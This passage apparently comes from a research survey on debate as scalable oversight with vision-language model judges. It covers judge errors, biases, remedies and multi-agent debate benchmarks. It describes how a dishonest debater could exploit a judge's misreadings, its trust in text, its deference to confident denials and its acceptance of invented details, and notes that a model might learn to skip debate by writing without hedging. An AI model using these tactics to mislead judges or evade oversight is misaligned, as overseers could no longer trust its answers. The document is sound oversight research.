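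Kenton and colleagues also suggested giving the participants different access to tools or to types of input. A blind judge is the extreme case of different access to input. A milder version would show everyone the full image but give only the debaters a tool for zooming or measuring. The judge could then check by eye whether a reported measurement was roughly plausible.

Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 with a deliberate capability gap used text, so estimates of how much these designs would help a judge of images still rest largely on inference. On text, Kenton and colleagues found that judges' decisions depended more on which model was debating when the debaters had an article hidden from the judge than when the judge had all the information. They suggest this is because a judge without the article has to rely on what the debaters say. If so, a judge with a clear view of the image will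 gain less from good debaters than a judge with a blurred view, but will also be harder for bad debaters to mislead.

A judge can still draw the wrong conclusion after a debater points it to the right place. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer, and traced 11 of the failures to the judge's errors in logic. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. A VLM judge could similarly fail to see a fracture even after a debater directs it to the right part of an X-ray.

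## What vision-language models get wrong when they judge claims about images

A VLM judge can misread an X-ray, or it can read the X-ray correctly and then abandon its reading because a debater disagrees. Some of a judge's errors are more or less random and only make the verdict less reliable. A debater can cause others on purpose, which gives a dishonest debater a way to win.

In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), VLM judges had to pick the better of two responses to each of 5,150 prompts, with experts labelling the correct choice. The best models reached 72% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and had the most room to improve on reasoning and safety. Choosing between two responses is only one of the skills a debate judge needs. Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VLRMBench*, criticised earlier benchmarks for testing a single skill of this kind, and tested 26 models on a broader set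 of 12,634 questions. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to how well a current judge would do.

### Misreading the image

Judges seem to have more trouble recognizing what is in an image than reasoning about it, at least on some questions. *VL-RewardBench* (2024), which tested 16 models, reports error rates above 67% when the judge had to decide whether something was present in an image or what it was, compared with 41.8% on reasoning tasks. A judge that guesses between two answers is wrong half the time, so an error rate of 67% would mean that the worse answer often looked better to the judge. The benchmark is deliberately difficult, and ordinary questions would produce fewer errors.

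Vision-language models also have trouble with charts. In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 65.2% correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 61.2%. The same models scored between 71% and 78% on the mathematical figures in MathVista. They were answering questions rather than judging a debate, but a judge must be able to read a chart to check what debaters claim about it.

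Small details disappear first when the image is poor. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) paired images with contradictory passages and then blurred the images. On scanned documents, a mild blur was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the passage's. On photographs, the change was more gradual. A judge will therefore probably rely more on the debaters' words as the image's resolution falls, and probably sooner for documents than for photographs.

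When a judge misreads an image, the mistake helps a debater whose wrong answer matches the misreading. If the debater sincerely believes its wrong answer, the match is mostly luck. But a debater trained to win would learn which mistakes the judge tends to make and choose its answers to fit, much as the liars in the digit game succeeded mostly with eights and nines.

### Believing text over the image

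Even a judge that sees the image correctly may believe a false description of it. In *Words or Vision* (2025), Deng, Cao and colleagues gave ten VLMs a question, an image and a false description that supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. On everyday photographs, the false description reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 79.5% to 28.7% and that of Qwen2-VL-7B from 85.5% to 50.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 70.8%, and Claude Sonnet's did not fall. But on MathVista, where the images are harder to interpret, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 58.9% to 41.2% and Claude Sonnet's from 56.3% to 49.3%.

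Deng and colleagues called this "blind faith in text", but Barua and colleagues later found a less dramatic explanation. They asked four newer open models each question with no evidence, with the passage alone, with the image alone, and with both. The first three answers predicted the fourth fairly well according to a simple rule:

preference = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence).

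Every term except the weights is a log-odds, positive if it favors the text's answer and negative if it favors the image's. The prior is the model's preference between the two answers before seeing any evidence. The rule, with two weights fitted for each model and dataset, accounted for between 69% and 86% of the variation in preferences, including on combinations of blurred images and garbled text that the researchers had not used for fitting. A rival rule, in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, did much worse.

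The text evidence was between 1.4 and 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, because a passage states its answer outright while a model has to work out what an image shows. Two of the four models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave the image more weight than the text, but not always enough to offset the difference in strength. Qwen3.5-4B still favoured the text on street scenes and similar photographs, where the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong.

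Barua and colleagues tested one passage against one image, whereas a debate has two arguments that contradict each other. If the rule carries over, the arguments should partly cancel out. Suppose the image adds 2 units of support for the truth and a well-written argument adds 3 units for its side, with equal weights and no prior. A judge who hears only a consultant arguing for a lie will believe the lie by 3 − 2 = 1. If an honest opponent's argument also adds 3, the judge will believe the truth by 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. But if the honest argument adds only 0.5, the judge will believe the lie by 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5. Belief in text would then be a serious problem for consultancy but would hurt debate only when the dishonest side argues better. This fits a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which consultancy made judges less accurate when they shared the image and debate made no clear difference.

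The amount of false text also affects accuracy. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) tested four small open models on 2,000 questions about objects, colours and spatial relations in photographs. The models received one caption containing the right answer and up to 20 copies that replaced this answer with a similar but false one, such as "under" for "on". Each doubling of the number of captions cut the odds of a correct answer by 43% to 57%, depending on the model. A debater with no word limit might likewise gain by making many false statements, although separate captions differ somewhat from one long argument.

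Training judges always to side with the image would be a mistake, because a judge with a blurred photograph should defer to a reliable description. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) warns that forcing a visual answer can do harm when the image is ambiguous, poor or deceptive. Basavaraj and Chandel therefore compared each model with an ideal observer that gives each source the weight it deserves. Two LLaVA models gave the text 23% and 32% too much weight relative to the image, while InternVL3 gave it 32% too little. Even so, when the only caption was false, InternVL3 switched to the false claim on 34.8% of the questions it had answered correctly with a true caption, and the weaker LLaVA model did so on 71.4%. Some of those correct answers probably came from the true caption rather than the image, so the figures overstate how often a model abandoned something it had seen.

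### Answering from what is usual

A judge's expectations about how things look can also mislead it. If a photograph shows a blue stop sign and one debater calls it red, the judge may agree because stop signs are usually red.

Basavaraj and Chandel used pairs of questions to distinguish this error from trust in text. In one question, a photograph of a cat might be captioned as a dog, and in the other, a photograph of a dog is captioned as a cat. A model that follows the captions answers "dog" and then "cat", while one that follows the images answers "cat" and then "dog". A model that answers "dog" both times is following neither. The four models gave the same answer to both questions in 27.9% to 40.6% of the pairs. Basavaraj and Chandel attribute this to a preference for certain concepts, but choosing at random would produce the same answer in half of the pairs, so some of these repeated answers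 may come from inconsistency.

The judge's expectations about what an image shows favour the debater who defends the ordinary answer. That debater is right about most images, so the error barely affects average accuracy, and a benchmark of typical photographs can miss it. The error does harm when the image shows something unusual, such as a rare fracture, because the honest debater then has to argue for an answer the judge rates as unlikely. Barua and colleagues' rule includes this expectation as the prior, which contributed at close to full strength in three of the four models. The prior belongs to the judge, so a second debater can't cancel it as it can cancel an argument, and the honest debater has to overcome it with stronger evidence.

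### Giving way to a confident denial

A debater may not need any evidence to change a VLM's answer. Zhu, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about images and contradicted every correct answer (*Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Multimodal Large Language Models*, first titled *Calling a Spade a Heart*). For example, if a model said a cat was facing the camera, they might reply that it was facing right. On a set of 1,287 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 70.9%, GPT-4o's from 69.2% to 35.6% and Qwen2-VL-72B's from 77.1% to 15.2%. The models often invented visual details to justify their new answers, and GPT-5 does so in a published example. Among the yes-or-no questions in the MME benchmark, accuracy fell most on those about counting.

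The tone of the denial also matters. When the user claimed that a professor had called the answer incorrect, all seven models tested were less accurate than after a neutral denial, although for two of them the difference was under 0.1 points. An angry denial had less consistent effects. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.0% after an angry denial, compared with 54.2% after a neutral one, but Qwen2-VL-72B scored higher after an angry denial, at 40.6% compared with 15.2%.

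Reasoning step by step does not stop models from abandoning correct answers when challenged. Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with challenges that could be as simple as "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer." Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy fell by 25.6 points for o4-mini, 26.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 28.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, by Pi, Miao and colleagues, reports that models defer to users more readily about images than about text. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues describe the same behaviour in models that watch video, which invent events or positions to support the answer they were pushed to accept.

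These experiments exaggerate the problem because the researchers challenged only correct answers, which meant accuracy could only fall. A model that reconsiders whenever someone disagrees would also correct some of its mistakes, but the experiments don't measure those corrections. A fairer test would also challenge wrong answers and compare how often the model revises each kind.

Unlike these models, a debate judge has usually not committed to an answer, and it hears denials from both sides. If the judge has formed its own view of the image, one debater will agree with it and the other will contradict it, so denial favours the debater the judge initially disagreed with. A judge that is usually right on its own would therefore lose more correct answers than it gained by giving way to denials. If the debaters take turns, the last speaker may have a further advantage, because nobody answers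 its denial.

A researcher could examine a judge's written reasoning to find the step at which the judge gives in to pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) divides a model's reasoning into five kinds of step, including reading the image, acknowledging the user's belief and committing to an answer. A judge that changes its description of the image under pressure has a different problem from one that keeps describing the image correctly but rules against that description.

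### Accepting invented details

A debater can also describe things that are not in the image. This can fool a judge that doesn't check the description against the image, and many VLM judges hardly check. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models score responses to questions about images from 1 to 10. They then changed one of the inputs and had the models score the same responses again. In one test they replaced the image with a black rectangle, and in another with an unrelated image, so the details in the response no longer matched anything the judge could see.

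The table shows how far the judges lowered their scores, as a share of the largest possible reduction. For example, a judge that went from 9 to 7 would have lowered its score by 2 out of a possible 8, which is 0.25. Higher figures are better in every column.

| Judge | Image blacked out | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
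| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Nearly all judges detected when the response didn't fit the question, but many hardly reacted when it didn't fit the image. General ability alone doesn't explain the difference between judges, since o3 and GPT-5.1 are strong models and did far worse than Gemini 3 Pro. A larger model or training as a judge doesn't guarantee a better result either. The 72B version of LLaVA-Critic, a family of models trained to evaluate responses, reacted less to an unrelated image than the 7B version did.

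Perhaps a judge should decline to score a response about a black image instead of giving it a low score. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges that were allowed to abstain. The judges abstained on between 6.5% and 26.1% of the responses, and their overall results hardly changed.

A response about a different image is easy to catch, so a judge that misses it will probably also miss a single false detail. Comparing two accounts may help a little, but the small VLMs in Khanbayov and Kurban's test often failed to prefer the accurate one. Missing false details favours the dishonest debater, who can invent whatever the argument needs, while the honest one is limited to what the image shows. The honest debater's best reply is to name the false detail, but the judge still has to check the image to see who is right.

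### Length, order and family resemblance

Some errors come from the length or order of the responses rather than from the image. Lee and colleagues gave five judges pairs of responses with the same meaning but different lengths, and some judges strongly favoured the longer one. Swapping the order of two responses also changed some verdicts, though their charts show that length had a larger effect. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured both biases in a similar task, in which models judged spoken dialogue. The models had a 17.3% bias towards longer responses, compared with 12.9% for human judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 4.7% bias towards the first response.

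A judge's bias towards longer arguments favours whichever debater writes more. Both debaters can do this in principle, but one who makes things up can always add more. A bias towards one speaking position adds noise if experimenters assign the positions at random. If the honest debater always goes first, the bias makes debate look better or worse than it is.

A judge may also prefer a debater that resembles it. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs caption 4,500 images, then score their own and each other's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. A model might rate its own captions highly because they are good, so the researchers adjusted for how highly each judge scored captions in general and how highly the other judges scored each model's captions. After this adjustment, all 12 models favoured their own captions. InternVL2.5-8B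 had the strongest preference, rating its own captions 3.02 standard deviations above the average of all the judges. With 12 judges, the largest possible value is about 3.3. This measure shows how far a judge departs from the others, not how many points it adds. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 out of 1, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69.

Some models in the LLaVA family also favoured one another's captions, perhaps because they share components and training data. A similar preference could have affected the debates of Adhikari and Lapata, where the judge and at least two of the four debaters were built on Qwen. When judge and debaters are copies of one model, as in the 2024 experiment with Gemini, any preference for its own style applies equally to both sides.

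### A dispute over the number of people

A dispute over a count shows how several of these errors interact and what a judge can do about them. Suppose a photograph of a market stall shows seven people, one of them a child half hidden behind an adult. Debater A says seven and debater B says six. The judge misses the child, counts six and is about to rule for B.

Instead, the judge asks both debaters to mark every person they have counted. A places seven marks and B places six, all on people A also marked, so they disagree only about whether there is a person at A's seventh mark. The judge enlarges that part of the photograph, sees a child's face and rules for A. As in the game of counting primes, the judge only has to check the last item and doesn't have to count.

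Asking for marks also works if the liar claims too many people. If B had said eight, it would have had to put its eighth mark on something that isn't a person, or mark the same person twice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues describe a model that correctly counted four people wearing hats, then changed its answer to five when it was told, without any reason given, that it was wrong. If marks were required, whoever claimed a fifth hat would have to show where it is.

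Checking one marked person instead of counting everyone helps more in larger groups. If a judge detects each person with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, and never counts anything else as a person, it counts seven people correctly 70% of the time and 20 people only 36% of the time. Checking one marked person would succeed 95% of the time in either group. However, a liar would leave out the person who is hardest to see, so the real chance of success would be lower.

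There are several situations in which pointing doesn't rescue the verdict:

- The judge can't make out the child even in the enlarged crop. It then has to choose between A's claim that this is a face and B's claim that it is a bag, and the better argument may win.
- The debaters agree on the place but not on what counts. If the seventh mark is on a reflection in a shop window or a person on a poster, the dispute is about the meaning of the question.
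- Both debaters miss the same person. If there are really eight people and neither debater marks the eighth, the judge confirms seven.
- The judge doesn't look. If B says firmly that the mark is on a coat hanging from a hook, a judge that believes text over images may accept this without checking the crop.

In the last case, the request for marks worked, but the judge failed to use the result. None of the studies in this section measured how often a VLM judge in a debate would do this.

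### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to focus on the image, but this has a small effect. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 14.2% of conflicts between text and image when Deng and colleagues told it to focus on the image, and in 16.8% when they told it to focus on the text. The order of the inputs may matter more, since models relied more on the text when it came before the image, and an experimenter can easily put the image first.

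A more detailed prompt can improve judgments. Lee and colleagues told judges to break the task into criteria and inspect the question, image and response separately before combining the results. The average score across all their tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, but only from 0.647 to 0.653 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. A simpler instruction to verify all three inputs lowered LLaVA-Critic-7B's score to 0.600. With separate checks, the judge has to write a longer answer for every verdict.

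Letting the judge reason before it answers usually helps it notice that the image is missing. With reasoning, the figure for a blacked-out image rose from 0.54 to 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.11 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but fell from 0.34 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL-8B. *VL-RewardBench* similarly reports that extra computation helped larger judges and could make smaller ones worse. This is a drawback for scalable oversight, which relies on weaker judges.

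Another option is to have the judge answer twice. Basavaraj and Chandel compared each model's answer from the image alone with its answer after reading the text. Accepting only consistent answers improved accuracy when the text was misleading, but left some questions unanswered. Reverting to the image-only answer whenever the two differed failed when the image was badly degraded. In a debate, the judge could record its answer before reading any arguments, and a person could review the cases where that answer changed. Discarding every change would defeat the purpose of the debate, because it would also discard the honest debater's corrections.

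Developers who control the judge's weights can also train it. Deng and colleagues reduced models' belief in text by fine-tuning them on a small number of examples that included true, false and irrelevant text. According to *VL-RewardBench*, training LLaVA-OneVision-7B to judge raised its accuracy by 14.7%. *Don't Deceive Me* (2025) describes a method that helps a model resist false denials by changing how it distributes its attention. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 24.7% after a denial, and the method raised it to 43.3%, recovering about half of the loss.

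The main remedy for preferences unrelated to the image is to repeat the judgment. Showing the judge each debate in both orders exposes verdicts that depend on position. A word limit also helps by reducing the advantage of length. Koyama and colleagues found that combining the scores of several VLMs reduced the preference for particular models without making the scores less accurate. However, repetition requires more computation. A panel of three judges that reads every debate in both orders gives six verdicts instead of one, and if each judge also examines two enlarged crops per verdict, the panel processes 12 more images.

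## Debates in which several models seek a joint answer about an image

Developers build many "multi-agent debate" systems to get a better answer than one model gives alone, rather than for oversight. In these consensus debates, several models answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. A vote or an additional model then turns the final answers into a joint one. For example, two of three VLMs reading a bar chart might put the tallest bar at 40 while the third puts it at 45. If the third explains that the axis starts at 5 instead of 0, the other two may look again and switch to 45. Some systems for checking news photographs use the same format.

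In debate as oversight, each side defends its answer throughout and tries to win, and a weaker judge decides. In a consensus debate, the models share a goal and may change their answers. The system that combines those answers is usually as strong as the debaters, often because it is a copy of the same model. The format in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* falls in between, because the models cooperate but a weaker judge makes the final decision.

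Models in a consensus debate gain nothing by deceiving each other, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show that a weaker judge would catch a lie. The results do give some evidence of how often one VLM notices that another has misread an image, and how often arguing moves a VLM from a right answer to a wrong one. Models that overlook each other's honest mistakes would presumably also overlook mistakes that a debater was trying to hide. But a debater that is rewarded for finding faults may look harder for them than one that isn't.

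### Three debate methods on the same questions

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared three debate methods on 13 datasets, seven with only text and six with images. They sampled 500 questions from each dataset and tested nine base models, five of which accept images. Adhikari and Lapata also used two of the image datasets, MME and MathVista, in their debates. The other four image datasets were MathVision (mathematics problems with figures), PathVQA (pathology images), and MME-Reasoning and VisualPuzzles (both logic puzzles).

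Two of the methods are cooperative. In LLM Debate, three copies of a model each give an answer, read the others' answers and revise their own, for two rounds. DMAD also uses three copies, for three rounds, but each must reason in a different way. One answers directly, and the other two follow different step-by-step procedures. The third method, Div-MAD, is adversarial. One copy takes the affirmative side and a second must argue against it as devil's advocate, for up to three rounds.

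The table gives average percentage accuracy over the six image collections. The majority vote is over five independent attempts by one model.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Majority vote | LLM Debate | DMAD | Div-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 41.7 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 39.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 19.0 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7 | 47.9 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 39.1 |
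| InternVL3-14B | 49.4 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 37.9 |

DMAD had the highest average for every model, but its lead over a direct answer ranged from 0.1 to 6.0 points. On text questions, it did worse than a direct answer for all five models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that an image contains more for different ways of reasoning to pick up, whereas the extra perspectives mostly hinder reasoning about a text question.

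DMAD's gains over majority voting are probably smaller than they look. The votes were among answers reached by reasoning step by step, which sharply lowered accuracy on the pathology images in PathVQA. GPT-4o-mini scored 39.6% there when it answered directly and 14.4% when it reasoned first. Without PathVQA, DMAD's lead over majority voting falls from 4.5 points to 1.5 for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.8 to 0.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A vote among direct answers would have been a harder baseline to beat.

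Li and colleagues also conclude that debate helps most with reasoning. Their example with images is InternVL3-14B, whose reported score on VisualPuzzles rises from 40.2% to 54.2% with LLM Debate. But the average they report in the same table row implies a score of 45.2%, so 54.2% is probably a typo with two digits swapped, and the gain is probably 5 points instead of 14.

Small differences between methods may not hold up when the tests are repeated. In *DREAM*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) reran the debate methods on the same six collections. With InternVL3-8B, LLM Debate scored 48.9% and DMAD 48.5%, both slightly below the 49.7% for a direct answer. Div-MAD again came last, at 34.4%.

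### Agreeing on the wrong answer

When Li and colleagues added rounds of debate with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, accuracy fluctuated or levelled off. They found adding participants more promising. LLM Debate scored 66.6% with two copies of the model, 67.8% with three, 67.2% with four, 66.4% with five and 70.2% with six. The upward trend depends on the last score, and accuracy on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

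To find out why debates fail, Li and colleagues sorted 100 failed cases by hand. In 65, the participants had reinforced one another's false assumptions, which the researchers call collective delusion. In 17, a participant had given the right answer during the debate, but the final step did not select it. In the remaining 18, either a participant had abandoned a right answer to agree with the others, or the debate had deteriorated into repetition and broken formatting.

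The 17 cases most closely resemble a judge's error in debate as oversight, since the right answer was available and the system chose another. The 65 cases would be harder for any judge to correct, because copies of one model tend to misread an image in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of how easily a second copy agrees with the first. A MathVision question asks which sparrow in a line has turned around, and the right answer is Bernhard. One copy argues that it must be Elsa, at the end of the line, and the next accepts this logic without checking the picture.

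Debates between different models, which might make different mistakes, did not consistently score higher than debates between copies of the best single model. On three image collections, LLM Debate scored 61.9% with different models and 62.6% with copies of the best one. For DMAD the figures were 58.3% and 63.2%. Div-MAD seemed to be an exception, with 49.6% for different models and 46.0% for copies. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores in the main results average 49.5% on those three collections, so the exception may only reflect variation between runs.

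### Whether opposition is to blame

Div-MAD was the least accurate of the three debate methods for all five models that accept images, and for three of them it was less accurate than a direct answer. Li and colleagues think that adversarial exchanges introduce noise and conflicting logic that disrupt the reasoning. If so, that would be a problem for debate as oversight, where the debaters always oppose each other.

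One result on MME's yes-or-no questions fits their explanation. InternVL3-8B answered 85.0% correctly by itself and 50.2% after Div-MAD, which is about what guessing would give. When the first copy is right about a yes-or-no question, an opponent that must disagree has to argue for the wrong answer, so with a model that is right 85% of the time, the opponent argues for the wrong answer on most questions. Some of the lost points may not come from persuasion. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's direct answers scored 40.2% on the same questions, worse than guessing, so some responses probably contained no usable answer.

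But Li and colleagues tested only one adversarial method, and besides being adversarial, it differs from the other two in having two participants instead of three and in being able to stop early. Nguyen and colleagues blame the early stopping, which they say cuts off discussions before the participants have settled what the image shows. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Div-MAD did use far fewer input tokens than LLM Debate, 2.57 million in total compared with 9.38 million. Yet if extra rounds add little to the cooperative methods, it is not obvious why losing a round should make an adversarial one so much worse. Running Div-MAD without early stopping would show whether early stopping is the cause.

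The wording of the prompts is another possible reason that adversarial debate can make answers worse. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) starts from the same adversarial method, but its prompt tells the negative side to "Disagree when warranted" and lets it agree. A judge, which is the same model and also sees the image, ends the debate when one side is clearly better or after five rounds. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this version beat a single step-by-step answer on all three of the paper's image collections, by at least 1.5 points and at most 3.4 or 3.5, so opposition doesn't have to make answers worse.

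This comparison is also confounded, because the model and the questions were different. The baseline was also easier to beat, since step-by-step answers did worse than direct ones for all five models in M3MAD-Bench. A proper test would keep the model, the questions and the number of rounds fixed, and change only whether the opponent has to disagree. Without such a test, forced disagreement seems more likely to be the problem than opposition in general. Elasky and colleagues, whose debates on text did help, also let the critic agree.

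Even a clear result from these experiments would be weak evidence about debaters that have learned to win, because nobody rewarded the opponent for finding real errors and no weaker judge relied on it to find them.

### What a debate about an image costs

A VLM has to process the image again each time it contributes, as well as everything the others have written. Suppose *N* models debate for *R* rounds, the image takes up *v* tokens, each message takes up *m* tokens, and every model reads all the messages from earlier rounds. Leaving out the question itself, the models read

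*NRv* + *N*²*mR*(*R* − 1)/2 tokens.

With three models, three rounds, 1,000 tokens for the image and 200 for each message, a debate uses 9,000 image tokens and 5,400 message tokens. A single answer uses 1,000 image tokens. Higher resolution also adds more tokens to this debate than to a single answer, since each extra image token is counted nine times.

Fan and colleagues counted Gemini 2.0 Flash's input and output tokens per question. The table gives accuracy, with tokens in brackets. The last row shows their own system, which uses debate on only some questions.

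| Method | OKVQA | VQA-v2 | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 88.3% (1,945) | 77.5% (2,245) | 86.0% (1,720) |
| Majority vote of five | 89.2% (11,031) | 77.6% (14,013) | 86.2% (9,833) |
| Debate on every question | 89.8% (7,803) | 81.0% (8,796) | 89.4% (6,777) |
| Selective debate | 90.3% (2,601) | 81.3% (3,489) | 90.8% (2,893) |

Debating every image question used about four times as many tokens as answering it once. The ratio was higher for text questions, between 4.4 and 6.2, but a single answer to a text question uses few tokens. A debate added roughly 2,600 to 3,400 tokens to a text question and 5,000 to 6,600 to an image question. Debate was more accurate than majority voting on all three collections and used fewer tokens.

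Which debate method the models use matters as much as whether they debate. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DMAD was 0.3 points more accurate than LLM Debate but used about three times as many input tokens (27.96 million).

### Debating only some questions

Most debates don't change whether the answer is correct. Fan and colleagues found that on VQA-v2, debate corrected a wrong answer on 9.2% of the questions and overturned a right one on 5.7%. The figures were 7.9% and 4.5% on ScienceQA, and 4.9% and 3.4% on OKVQA. So for every ten answers debate corrected, it made six or seven right answers wrong. This is probably the paper's most useful finding for oversight, because the net gain in accuracy doesn't show how often debate leads a capable model to abandon a right answer.

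Their system tries to predict which debates are worth holding:

1. One model answers the question step by step, then argues against its own answer and states its confidence in each side.
2. Software extracts 41 features from the question and the response, such as hedging words and measures of readability.
3. A small neural network, trained on two other datasets, combines these features and the model's confidence into a score between 0 and 1.
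4. If the score is below 0.7, a debate follows. Otherwise, the first answer stands.

The network is needed because stated confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer is correct. Wrong answers often came with very high confidence, and a rival system that relied on confidence alone reached only 78.6% on VQA-v2.

Selective debate took place on 4.4% of the OKVQA questions, 7.2% of VQA-v2 and 10.1% of ScienceQA. It was slightly more accurate than debating every question, and on these datasets it used 57% to 67% fewer tokens. On VQA-v2, it skipped debates that would have corrected 4.9% of the answers, more than half of all the corrections available, but it also skipped debates that would have changed 5.3% from right to wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

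A supervisor could not simply adopt this rule. A high score can mean that an answer is right, or that it is wrong but so fluent and coherent that a debate is unlikely to correct it. Skipping debate in both cases makes sense for saving tokens, but in oversight, confident wrong answers most need an opponent. A model with a reason to avoid debate could also learn to do so by writing without hedging.

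### Participants that cannot see the image

In most of these systems, every participant is a VLM. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) divides the work so that strong text-only models can take part too. Solver models see the image, propose answers and explain them. Reflectors, which may or may not see the image, rate each solution as right, wrong or uncertain and explain why. An orchestrator model summarises the criticism and turns it into questions that make each solver re-examine part of the problem. According to the 2026 version of *WISE*, the orchestrator works without the image. The rounds continue until the participants agree or reach a limit.

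This avoids some of the cost of having everyone read everyone else, because each solver receives one summary. To combine the answers, Cherian and colleagues adapt the Dawid–Skene method, which statisticians developed to estimate how reliable several fallible observers are when nobody knows the true answers. In its basic form, the probability that the true answer is *a*, given the answers *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on from the different models, is

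P(*a* | answers) ∝ P(*a*) × *p*₁(*b*₁ | *a*) × *p*₂(*b*₂ | *a*) × …,

where *p*ⱼ(*b* | *a*) is how often model *j* answers *b* when the truth is *a*. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and says yes, while two models that are right 60% of the time say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the reliable model outweighs the majority. The version in WISE estimates the reliability of solvers and reflectors together, and gives later rounds more weight.

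The method estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement over many questions, assuming that the models make mistakes independently. Collective delusion violates that assumption. Two VLMs that misread images in the same way will often agree, so the method will rate them as reliable and give them more influence.

Cherian and colleagues report that, on visual mathematics puzzles and questions about charts, WISE was 2–7% more accurate than earlier consensus debates and ways of combining answers. A text-only reflector is much like a blind judge, except that the solver has no reason to mislead it. Running the same reflector with and without the image would directly measure how much a critic loses by not seeing the image, without the added complication of debaters who try to win.

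### Sharper views and shared crops

Two other systems change what the participants see. Nguyen and colleagues vary the image's resolution, since a dense chart may need more detail than a simple photograph. Before the debate, each copy of the model answers once at a different resolution, such as half, normal and double. The system then measures how uncertain the copy was by averaging over the *n* tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ of its response:

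uncertainty = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ),

where *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote it. Resolutions that produced unusually confident answers go forward to the debate. If no copy was confident, every copy gets the image at all of the resolutions.

The system uses the same measure to counter group pressure. If a copy is much less certain in the last round than in some earlier one, the system attributes its new answer to that pressure and restores the old one. The difference must exceed half the standard deviation of that copy's uncertainty over the rounds.

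Adding the two changes to LLM Debate raised average accuracy from 47.0% to 50.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 48.9% to 51.4% for InternVL3-8B and from 43.9% to 45.4% for Gemma-3-4B. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained 0.1 points. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, token use per question rose about 45%, from 21,416 to 30,989.

Choosing the resolution may contribute less than restoring answers. When Nguyen and colleagues added only the restoring step to DMAD and always halved the resolution, three models averaged 49.7%, compared with 50.2% when the system chose the resolution. The restoring step is sensitive to its threshold. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was 50.2% at a threshold of 0.5 standard deviations, 47.2% at 0.75 and 45.3% at 1. A higher threshold restores fewer answers, so accuracy should have moved toward the 48.9% scored without restoring any, but it fell below that. Some of the gain may be due to chance or a lucky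 setting.

In *AIM* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), the participants can send each other, besides text, a graph that lists objects and how they relate, or crops of the image. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs.

| What the participants exchange | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.9 | 6,615 |
| Graph | 60.6 | 8,921 |
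| Crops | 71.2 | 6,455 |
| Text and crops | 77.6 | 6,060 |
| Text, graph and crops | 77.5 | 7,833 |
| Chosen for each question | 80.1 | 6,334 |

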